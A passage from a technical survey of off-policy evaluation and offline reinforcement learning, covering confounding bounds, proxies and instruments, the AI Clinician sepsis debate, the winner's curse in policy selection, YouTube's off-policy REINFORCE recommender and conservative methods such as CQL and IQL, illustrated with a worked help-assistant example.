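Off-policy evaluation is more promising if confounding affects only one known step. Namkoong and colleagues argue that this is plausible when an expert makes one decision using unrecorded information and others then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. For example, in sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, an undiagnosed heart condition may delay the first antibiotics, while later treatment depends on the measurements in the patient's chart.

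A crude lower bound for positive outcomes divides the whole estimate by $\Gamma$. Theirs is tighter because it leaves alone the outcomes of people who actually received the action. For everyone else it uses a pessimistic prediction, from a regression that penalises overestimates $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underestimates. With $\Gamma=2$ in the worked case, half of the customers contribute the observed 0.72 and the other half a pessimistic 0.56, so the lower bound is 0.64. The crude bound is 0.36. (The true value of 0.60 is below 0.64 because the real $\Gamma$ is 16.)

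They tested the method on a sepsis simulator with confounding of $\Gamma=5$ in the first decision. Their bound supported the conclusion that immediate antibiotics were better for values of $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while the crude bound supported it only up to 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, ordinary estimates favoured the worse of two policies, and the new bound showed that confounding could explain its apparent advantage. Both simulations confined confounding to one step by design, and the method does not extend easily even to two. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) handles long interactions differently, by applying Kallus and Zhou's kind of limit to the propensities in every state.

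### Proxies and instruments

A log may contain indirect evidence of a fact it does not record, such as whether a user is an expert. Suppose 80% of experts and 20% of novices use technical terms in their questions. Weighting separately for questions with and without technical terms lowers the estimate for long replies only from 0.72 to 0.69, because each group still mixes experts and novices.

A second proxy can remove the remaining bias. Suppose 80% of experts and 20% of novices have also turned on the product's advanced settings, which staff cannot see. Among customers who used technical terms and got long replies, 76.5% have the settings on and 77.6% were satisfied. Among those who got long replies but used no technical terms, the figures are 50% and 60%. The analyst looks for two scores, one for each setting, whose average matches satisfaction in both groups:

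$$0.765\,h_{\text{on}}+0.235\,h_{\text{off}}=0.776,\qquad 0.5\,h_{\text{on}}+0.5\,h_{\text{off}}=0.6.$$

The solution is $h_{\text{on}}=0.93$ and $h_{\text{off}}=0.27$. Half of all customers have the settings on, so the average score is 0.60, the true value.

This works only if technical terms do not themselves affect satisfaction, the settings do not influence staff, and the two proxies are related only through expertise. The proxies must also capture every confounder, so a third type of customer would require richer proxies. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) develops the idea for sequences of decisions with a hidden state.

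An instrument is something that changes the action, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose the company randomly shows staff a reminder to write in detail, which raises the share of long replies from 50% to 70%. The estimated effect of a long reply is the change in satisfaction divided by this change in share. If 60% of customers are satisfied with or without the reminder, the estimate is 0/0.2, or zero, which is correct. But if the reminder also makes staff more polite and that raises satisfaction by 2 points, the estimate becomes 0.02/0.2, or 10 points. The ratio also measures the effect only on customers whose replies the reminder changed, so estimating a policy's value for all customers requires assuming that the others would respond similarly.

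Online platforms already create possible instruments when they compare algorithms. Athey and colleagues note that random assignment to an algorithm changes the content people receive without directly affecting outcomes. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) uses instruments to estimate a policy's value.

### Adding a small randomised sample

The company could also choose the length of each of 200 replies by coin flip. The difference in satisfaction between the two lengths would have a standard error of about 7 points. That estimate would be precise enough to cast serious doubt on the log's 24-point gap, but not to detect a real effect of 3 points.

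Weighting the two sources by their precision would be a mistake, because the log's standard error shrinks as it grows but its bias does not. For always sending long replies, the weighted average would be about 0.70 with the original log of 1,000 records, and almost exactly 0.72 with a log 100 times longer. A safer method is to train a reward model on the log and apply the doubly robust estimator to the randomised replies alone, since their propensities are known. The randomised group must also resemble the people the policy will serve. Kallus and Zhou note that the hormone trial included few younger women, the group for whom treatment could be worthwhile.

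### The AI Clinician

Doctors treating sepsis must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and when to start vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy for these decisions, trained on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. Every four hours, the AI Clinician assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations. The reward in training was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

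The researchers built 500 versions and chose the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They evaluated it on 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, using self-normalised importance weights. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to those it recommended.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gave reasons to distrust both kinds of evidence. The group, which included three of the AI Clinician's creators, trained similar policies on the same Boston database and noticed that the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Those patients usually received aggressive treatment and often died anyway. Almost none had gone untreated, so the data contained no evidence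 that withholding treatment was worse.

Of 3,855 patients in the test data, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all others, including the doctors' own. That estimate used only patients who received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

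The comparison of doses was no more reliable. Mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the learned policy, but the same pattern appeared for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that gave no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to match the doses that survivors received.

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician. They observed that in most of the 500 versions, giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' treatment. They also asked for evidence that the model of patients' progress fitted the data, and objected to its recommending vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure.

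In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the no-drug estimate counts only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician does not share this bias because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. When they simulated doctors' decisions in their model, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in reality. They stressed that the system was a proof of concept, far from ready for clinical use.

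The reply shows that the AI Clinician is not effectively a no-drug policy, but it does not remove the confounding. A confounded model can still predict the average outcome of past decisions exactly. In the worked case, a model that predicts 72% satisfaction for long replies and 48% for short ones gives the correct average of 60% for the staff's own decisions, but the wrong average for any other mix of long and short replies. Agreement of 5% in a state also provides little coverage, because a patient's whole course of treatment has to match.

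Later work has examined how doctors would use the system. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed it against four clinical hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the system's advice affects prescriptions. In a simulated hospital setting, clinicians rejected most unsafe recommendations. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) continue this research in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

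Researchers have also studied narrower treatment decisions. In 2025, a team used reinforcement learning on 3,608 patients' records to derive a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock. Patients whose doctors had acted as the rule recommended were less likely to die. This association comes from observational records, so unrecorded differences between patients could explain part of it. The claim that the AI Clinician would save lives still appears to rest on the 2018 estimates. Its creators said then that it would need prospective clinical trials.

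## Learning a policy from single logged decisions

So far, the company has considered one new policy. A learning algorithm uses the log to choose among many policies, usually picking the one with the highest estimated value. That estimate tends to be too high, even if the log has good coverage and no confounders.

### Overestimation through selection

Suppose the company compares 100 policies that all have a true value of 0.50, using unbiased estimates whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected estimate is 0.50 + 2.51 × 0.02 = 0.55. With 10,000 policies it would be 0.58. Researchers call this overestimation the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It is weaker when the policies resemble one another, because their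 estimates then tend to have similar errors.

If the policies truly differ, part of the winner's lead is real. A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the winner an average estimate of 0.57 and an average true value of 0.54 if the true values also have a standard deviation of 0.02. Selection can even distort the estimate of a single policy if the company adopts it only when it looks better than the current one. If a policy is really 2 points worse and the standard error is 2 points, it looks better 16% of the time, and in those cases its estimate is 3 points too high on average.

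A flexible learner makes the problem worse because it can choose separately in every context. Suppose a log covers 100 topics, with ten short and ten long replies on each, and every reply has a 50% chance of satisfying the customer. For each topic, the learner picks the length that did better in the log. The higher of the two logged satisfaction rates averages 59%, so the learned policy appears to be 9 percentage points better than it is. That error is more than five times the standard error for a policy fixed in advance, which is 1.6 points. If the same 2,000 records covered only ten topics, the learned policy's estimated satisfaction rate would average 53%.

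The usual remedy is to learn the policy on one part of the log and evaluate it on another. This works with importance weights if the propensities are correct, but it can fail with the direct method. Suppose a model predicts 50% satisfaction for any kind of reply with few records. Videos have few records, and they actually satisfy 30% of customers. On topics where other replies satisfy 40%, the learner switches to videos. A second model, trained on the other half of the log, also predicts 50% for videos, so the estimated effect is a gain of 10 points, when satisfaction actually falls by 10.

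Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that such false gains can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate on held-out data, the treatments were random and the evaluation used separate data. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from learned policies, and all but two had evaluated the policies with a predictive model. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment, yet the model-based method estimated an employment gain of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee programmes, made with similar methods, ranged from 22% to 75%. After receiving this criticism, one of the teams behind those estimates found gains without relying on a predictive model, so the real programmes may well help.

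### Counterfactual risk minimisation

A policy can be a good choice even when its estimated value is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the loss from a bad choice depends only on which policy is chosen, not on its estimate. If 100 policies are equally good, choosing any of them loses nothing, however inflated its estimate. The risk of a bad choice is greater when some estimates are much noisier than others.

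Suppose one policy is close to the old one and has a true value of 0.60, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.01. Fifty others rely on rare actions and have true values of 0.50, and their estimates have independent standard errors of 0.06. The highest of the fifty estimates averages 0.63, and about nine times in ten it exceeds the better policy's estimate. If the company subtracts two standard errors from every estimate before comparing them, the better policy scores about 0.58, and one of the others scores higher only about 2% of the time.

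In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims derive a penalty of this kind from a bound on the error. Let $u_i=\min(w_i,M)\,r_i$ be the capped, weighted reward of record $i$, with rewards between 0 and 1. Capping can only lower the expected estimate, so the true value is at least the expected value of $u$. A version of Bernstein's inequality then limits how far the average of $u$ in the log is likely to be above its expected value, using the variance in the log. Applying the inequality to every policy in the class at once gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

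$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V_{\text{cap}}(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(u)}{n}}-\frac{15\,M\,C}{n-1},\qquad C=\log\frac{10N}{\delta},$$

where $N$ measures how many meaningfully different policies the class contains. The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the choice. Writing $\lambda$ for $\sqrt{18C}$ leaves the training objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \hat V_{\text{cap}}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(u)}{n}}.$$

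This is the estimated value minus $\lambda$ standard errors. For the help assistant's original log of 1,000 questions, where long replies did better, the best share of long replies depends on $\lambda$ (without a cap):

| $\lambda$ | Share of long replies | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 3.5 | 67% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 49% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.55 |

A large penalty brings the new policy close to the old one, which sent long replies 20% of the time. The constants in the bound are very conservative and, for 95% confidence, give a $\lambda$ of almost 10 even for a class containing a single policy. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore choose $\lambda$ by testing policies on held-out records.

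When rewards range from −1 to 0, actions missing from the log look ideal. The variance penalty does not correct this, because a policy that avoided every logged action would have no variance to penalise.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested the method on four data sets in which each example can have several labels. They simulated logs from a policy trained on 5% of the data and counted the wrong labels per example. On one set, the penalty reduced the average from 2.81 to 2.20. A model trained on the full labels averaged 1.19. On the other three sets, the reduction was between 0.3% and 3%. When the logging policy was almost deterministic, the learned policy only matched one that always took the logging policy's most probable action.

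### When pessimism is the wrong choice

Counterfactual risk minimisation is a form of pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. Suppose every policy's true value is within $c(\pi)$ of its estimate, and $\hat\pi$ has the highest value of $\hat V(\pi)-c(\pi)$. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

$$V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V(\hat\pi)-c(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V(\pi)-c(\pi)\ \ge\ V(\pi)-2c(\pi).$$

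The chosen policy is therefore almost as good as any policy that the log covers well. Picking the highest estimate gives a weaker guarantee, because the possible loss also includes $c(\hat\pi)$, which can be very large. In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee of the stronger kind that requires coverage only of the best policy's actions. They did this work for the advertising company Criteo to help avoid costly mistakes when replacing a live policy.

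The guarantee helps little if the log barely covers the good policies. Suppose a log has 900 short replies, half of them successful, and four long replies, three of them successful. The estimated success rate minus two standard errors is 0.47 for short replies and 0.32 for long ones. A pessimistic learner ranks replies by these lower bounds, so it keeps sending short ones and never collects the data to test whether long ones are better.

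Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study rules that score each action by its average reward plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of times the action appears in the log. A rule is pessimistic if $\alpha$ is negative and optimistic if it is positive. They prove that pessimistic, optimistic and neutral ($\alpha=0$) rules all have nearly the same worst-case guarantee. Optimism does better when the log contains plenty of data on the bad actions and little on the good ones. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has plenty of data, which is more likely when there are many actions or when the logging policy was designed to perform well.

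The choice between pessimism and optimism also depends on how long the service can keep learning after deployment. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, favour pessimism when the new policy will run only briefly. If the service can learn from new responses for a long time, optimism eventually does better because it tries uncertain actions. Their algorithm moves from pessimism to optimism as it collects data.

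Experimental results for pessimistic methods are mixed. In *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025), several of these methods, including the variance penalty, failed to beat a simpler training objective at any level of pessimism because they stayed too close to the logging policy. In *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025), a pessimistic method performed especially well when the logged data had poor coverage or the model was wrong.

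A cautious policy may still be the easiest to defend. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the policy most likely to pass a significance test against the old one makes small changes. Raising expected reward beyond that policy's level makes the improvement harder to prove. Some services require a new policy to pass such a test before they deploy it.

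### Policy gradients and YouTube's recommender

Large recommenders usually improve a policy by gradient ascent, adjusting its parameters $\theta$ in small steps that raise its estimated value. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of the value is an average over the log:

$$\nabla V(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\;r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\right].$$

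Training makes each logged action more likely in proportion to its reward and importance weight. When the data come from the current policy, the weight is 1 and the method is the REINFORCE algorithm.

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, used this method at YouTube to choose from millions of videos. They rejected methods that only allow small changes to the policy between rounds of data collection, because the videos and people's tastes change too fast. In a simulation with ten items, item $i$ earned a reward of $i$ and the logging policy favoured the worst items. Without importance weights, the learned policy gave each item a probability proportional to its reward times its logging probability, so the best item got 4.5% and the two middle items got 13.6% each. With the weights, the learned policy chose the best item every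 time.

YouTube could not record propensities because the log mixed the choices of several recommenders, some of them deterministic and outside the team's control. The researchers trained a second model to predict which video the mixture would show, given the user's history and context. This model shared the main policy's representation of the user but could not alter it during training. When two deterministic recommenders choose different videos, their pooled log can look like the output of one random recommender, so it has some of the variation that each lacks. But estimated propensities do not protect against confounders.

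YouTube also shows many videos at once. If the service draws $K$ times from $\pi_\theta$ and drops duplicates, a video appears with probability $1-(1-\pi_\theta)^K$. The derivative of this probability with respect to $\pi_\theta$ is the top-K multiplier, $K(1-\pi_\theta)^{K-1}$. Including it and capping the weights at $M$ gives

$$\nabla V\approx\frac1n\sum_i \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)},M\right)K\big(1-\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)\big)^{K-1}R_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i).$$

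Here $R_i$ is the reward over the following 4 to 10 hours. The formula uses only the current decision's weight and does not account for how the new policy would change earlier and later steps. With $K=16$, the multiplier is about 15.8 for a video with probability 0.001 and 0.08 for one with probability 0.3. The second video is already almost certain to appear, so the algorithm stops promoting it and leaves room for others. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that each video's expected reward does not depend on the others.

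Chen and colleagues tested the changes live on YouTube:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling videos for 5% of users and training on the results | +0.07% | not given |
| Adding importance weights | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adding the top-K multiplier, with $K=16$ | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| $K=1$ instead of 16 | −0.66% | not given |
| $K=2$ instead of 16 | −0.35% | not given |
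| $K=8$ instead of 16 | +0.15% | not given |
| $K=32$ instead of 16 | about the same | not given |
| Raising the cap from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | not given |

These effects cannot be added together because the team changed the production system between experiments. The loss from raising the cap is consistent with the winner's curse. The researchers suggest that a higher cap on the weights may let the policy overfit to a few actions that happened to earn high rewards.

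The evidence that users were more satisfied is weaker. Chen and colleagues read the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment, but total viewing time did not change significantly, so people may have spent less time on each video. With the top-K multiplier, viewing time rose but the number of videos viewed did not. Still, the live tests show that the method could improve viewing time in a mature system, where this model was only one of many suggesting videos to a separate ranking model.

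### Session-level REINFORCE

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) extend this method to music sessions in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*. They multiply the weights of up to ten consecutive recommendations, instead of using only the current recommendation's weight, and cap the product at 0.5. A like earns a reward of 1, and listening adds at most 0.1. They trained on a public data set of five billion interactions and tested on its final week.

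The doubly robust estimate of reward per session was 0.631 for the new policy and 0.618 for a model trained to predict tracks that people liked or finished. With one weight instead of ten, the new policy's estimate was 0.625. Other estimates make these small differences hard to trust. The importance-weighted estimate for the new policy was 1.47, although the average in the log was 0.59, and the direct method put the new policy only 0.001 above the simpler model. Matveev and colleagues also used these test results to choose ten weights and the cap, so selection may have inflated the result slightly. They call the lack of live results the main limitation of their study.

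### Choosing exercises for students

In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) learn a policy that chooses the difficulty of a student's next exercise. They fit a Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer is $\sigma(z-d)$, where $z$ is the student's proficiency, $d$ is the exercise's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reward is zero for a wrong answer and, for a correct one, the exercise's difficulty minus that of the easiest exercise available. The policy draws a difficulty from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on proficiency. It has only five parameters, which limits how far it can exploit errors in the log.

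The researchers estimated the logging policy separately for each round of exercises and tested the learned policies on students held out from training. On three of four data sets, the best self-normalised estimates were 22.5% to 38.9% above the old policy's value. The largest gain was on records from 100,000 students of Pix, a French service that teaches digital skills. The gain on the fourth was about 7%. On that data set, the Rasch model's ideal policy looked 21% better than the old policy by the direct method but 16% worse by self-normalised weighting, probably because the model was poorly calibrated.

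The reward does not measure learning, and the success rate it favours depends on the easiest exercise in the collection. For an average student, it favours exercises with a 73% chance of success on Pix but only 47% on ASSISTments 2015, mainly because the easiest Pix exercises are much easier. The proficiency estimates also use each student's complete record, including later answers that a tutor would not have when choosing an exercise. If students chose some exercises themselves, their own sense of what they could manage may be a confounder. Girard and colleagues used only existing records and have not tried the policy on students.

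## Offline reinforcement learning over many steps

A policy learned one decision at a time takes no account of how a reply changes the rest of a conversation. Most offline methods for longer interactions build on Q-learning, which searches for the best policy instead of evaluating a given one. It estimates $Q(x,a)$, the total reward expected after action $a$ in state $x$, by the same repeated regression as fitted Q evaluation. The difference is that each target assumes the best next action according to the current estimates:

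$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a').$$

The learned policy takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. Q-learning can train on data from any other policy, so it seems well suited to logs.

### Extrapolation error

The maximum in the target ranges over every possible action, including those missing from the log. Suppose the help assistant's log contains 1,000 conversations that pass through up to three states:

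| State | Action | What follows | Times in log | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Answer at once | End | 500 | 60% |
| Question asked | Ask for details | Details given | 500 | |
| Details given | Answer | End | 100 | 70% |
| Details given | Run a diagnostic | Diagnostic done | 400 | |
| Diagnostic done | Hand over to staff | End | 400 | 50% |
| Diagnostic done | Close the ticket | End | 0 | unknown |

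The log's average reward is 0.57. The best policy that the log supports asks for details and then answers, which earns 0.70.

A neural network returns a value for closing the ticket even though the log has no example of it. Suppose it predicts 0.9, when only 10% of customers would be satisfied. With $\gamma=1$, the last state is then worth 0.9 instead of 0.5. Running a diagnostic leads to that state, so its value also becomes 0.9, which is higher than the correct estimate of 0.7 for answering. Asking for details, one step earlier, is then also worth 0.9. The learned policy therefore asks for details, runs a diagnostic and closes the ticket. Its estimated satisfaction rate is 90%, but its true rate is 10%.

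*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem "extrapolation error". The estimates can do harm even if they are not too high on average, because taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high, so the winner's curse recurs at every step.

Online learning corrects such errors. An assistant that could experiment would close some tickets, find that about one customer in ten was satisfied, and lower its estimate. In offline learning, the estimate stays too high, even with more conversations from the same logging policy.

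Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two copies of a standard algorithm on the same data, but only one copy chose the actions that produced the data. The other copy did much worse in every trial. When they trained the algorithm on a million steps from an expert, it soon began choosing actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit.

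### Staying near the logging policy

One remedy is to restrict the maximum to actions that the log contains in that state:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(x',a')\in\text{log}}Q(x',a').$$

In the example, this gives the three states values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and the assistant learns to ask for details and then answer. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the rule does at least as well as the logging policy when each action always has the same result, because one record then shows exactly what the action does. But people's responses vary, and if the log's only closed ticket came from a customer who happened to be satisfied, the rule would value closing at 1.

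BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) is a practical algorithm for actions that never repeat exactly, such as a robot's movements. A generative model trained on the log generates $n$ plausible actions, a second network adjusts each by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the one with the highest $Q$. BCQ only imitates the log (behaviour cloning) when $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are large.

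Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a similar effect by adding one term to an existing online algorithm, TD3. Their method, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,Q(x,\pi(x))-(\pi(x)-a)^2\big],$$

where $a$ is the logged action and $\lambda$ sets the weight on estimated value. Suppose the action is the length of a reply and $Q$ rises by $k$ with each extra word. The best length is then the average logged length plus $\lambda k/2$. A small $\lambda$ therefore limits how far an error in $Q$ can move the policy. But if half the logged replies had 50 words and half had 400, the penalty would pull the policy towards 225 words, a length that the log never contains.

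### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of that name, changes the values instead of the policy. In its most common form it minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(x,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}Q(x,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The second term is the usual regression. The first term lowers the estimated values of actions that look good but are rare in the log, and raises the values of common actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated value of a policy is very likely to be at or below its true value, although estimates for individual actions can still be too high.

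In the example, no record counteracts the penalty on closing the ticket, so the value of closing falls below that of handing over. The penalty also lowers the value of answering after asking for details, because the logging policy chose that answer only 20% of the time. With $\alpha=0.05$, this value falls from 0.70 to 0.62, which is still higher than the value of answering at once, and the policy earns 0.70. With $\alpha=0.1$, it falls to 0.55, so the assistant answers at once and earns 0.60. The penalty depends on the proportions of the actions, not on the number of records, so a log ten times longer would give the same result unless the analyst also reduced $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues note that their guarantee needs a smaller $\alpha$ as the data grow.

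### Never querying unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) computes no values for unseen actions during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a separate estimate $V(x)$ of how good the better logged actions are. They fit it by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}[Q(x,a)<V(x)]\big|\,\big(Q(x,a)-V(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

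With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the logged actions. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to actions whose value exceeds $V$, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best logged action. The target for $Q$ is $r+\gamma V(x')$.

After the customer gives details, the log contains an action worth 0.7 (20% of the time) and one worth 0.5 (80%). The choice of $\tau$ decides whether asking for details looks better than answering at once, which is worth 0.60:

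| $\tau$ | Value of asking for details | Preferred opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | Answer at once |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | Answer at once |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | Ask for details |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | Ask for details |

A value of 0.7 is too low here, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a balance between exploiting the best logged actions and avoiding noise.

The estimate compares the average values of actions rather than individual outcomes, so one lucky result doesn't make an action look good. If the same formula with $\tau=0.9$ were applied directly to the outcomes of answering at once, it would give 0.93 instead of 0.60.

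IQL then trains a policy to imitate the log, with each action weighted by $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$. With $\tau=0.9$ and $\beta=10$, the share of answers after the customer gives details rises from 20% to 65%, and the policy earns 0.62. A larger $\beta$ brings its earnings closer to 0.70 but makes the policy more sensitive to errors in $Q$.

### What covering one good policy guarantees

The guarantee for pessimism in single decisions extends to a pessimistic version of Q-learning, which works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_t(x,a)$ from each estimate. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a simple version in which the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the log contains action $a$ in state $x$.

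Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show why this works. Let $\iota_t(x,a)$ be what the target for an action would be with unlimited data, minus the algorithm's estimate. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the learned one, then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \sum_t\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_t]-\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_t].$$

The second sum follows the learned policy, which tends to choose overestimated actions. For closing the ticket, $\iota$ is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and subtracting this negative number makes the possible loss large. If every penalty is at least as large as the error it guards against, $\iota$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma$. Subtracting the second sum can then only reduce the loss, which is at most twice the total penalty along the path of the best policy, however well or poorly the log covers bad policies.

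Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this coverage by $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy would take an action in some state and how often the log contains it. In the example, the best policy answers after getting details in every conversation, and the log does so in 10%, so $C^*=10$. With $S$ states and $N$ records, the loss of their pessimistic method is at most of the order of

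$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}}.$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many records. If the log comes almost entirely from the best policy, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ instead, so twice as many records halve it. The same argument works for any good policy in place of the best one. If a policy relies on actions missing from the log, its ratio is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

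Rashidinejad and colleagues also found a case where imitation works better than pessimism. If there is only one state and the logging policy takes the best action more than half the time, choosing the most common action in the log has an error probability that falls exponentially as the log grows, but the pessimistic rule has no such guarantee.

The bound depends on the number of states, which is a serious obstacle for conversations because they hardly ever repeat. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of records needed can grow with the number of states even when a model generalises between them, so guarantees for general models add a condition such as completeness.

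Many logs also contain only one rating for a whole conversation. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best then takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories of $H$ steps, even with good coverage and completeness. Doubling the length of the conversations therefore requires 16 times as many trajectories. If an interaction succeeds only when every step does, as in a booking that any mistake would ruin, the number can grow as $2^H$.

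When people compare interactions instead of rating them, the rewards come from a model, and its errors spread backwards in the same way. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces $\gamma$ wherever several value models disagree, so that uncertain future rewards count for less. This makes the value estimates more cautious because the rewards in *OPRIDE* are never negative. On some simulated robot tasks, the method learned good policies from as few as ten human-style comparisons.

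### Offline reinforcement learning against imitation

Early papers reported large gains. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues found that CQL often achieved two to five times the reward of earlier methods and was the only method they tested that beat behavioural cloning on several human datasets. Recent comparisons with more careful tuning are less favourable.

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) compared ten algorithms on nine data sets. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, performed best on five of them at one or more amounts of live tuning, and IQL did so on four, but neither was consistently good. Methods that learn a simulator from the log and train a policy inside it did not beat cloning on any task other than simulated walking and running.

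A much larger study changes the picture again. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten algorithms on 114 data sets from simulated robots, mazes and Atari games. No algorithm dominated:

| Source of the data | Leading method | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| People controlling the system | ACT | Imitates short sequences of actions |
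| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | IQL | Offline reinforcement learning |
| Scripted controllers | BCQ | Offline reinforcement learning |
| Cloned policies | Decision Transformer | Imitates, given a desired total reward |
| Atari games | Filtered cloning | Imitates only the highest-scoring trajectories |

ACT was also best overall on the robot and maze tasks, where CQL came last. On Atari, CQL was third of the five methods tested, behind filtered and ordinary cloning. IQL and ReBRAC were much less competitive on human data than elsewhere. These rankings depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of ten data sets, about a quarter of the subsets had a clear winner that differed from the full set's, so Jackson and colleagues' ranking from nine data sets is weak evidence.

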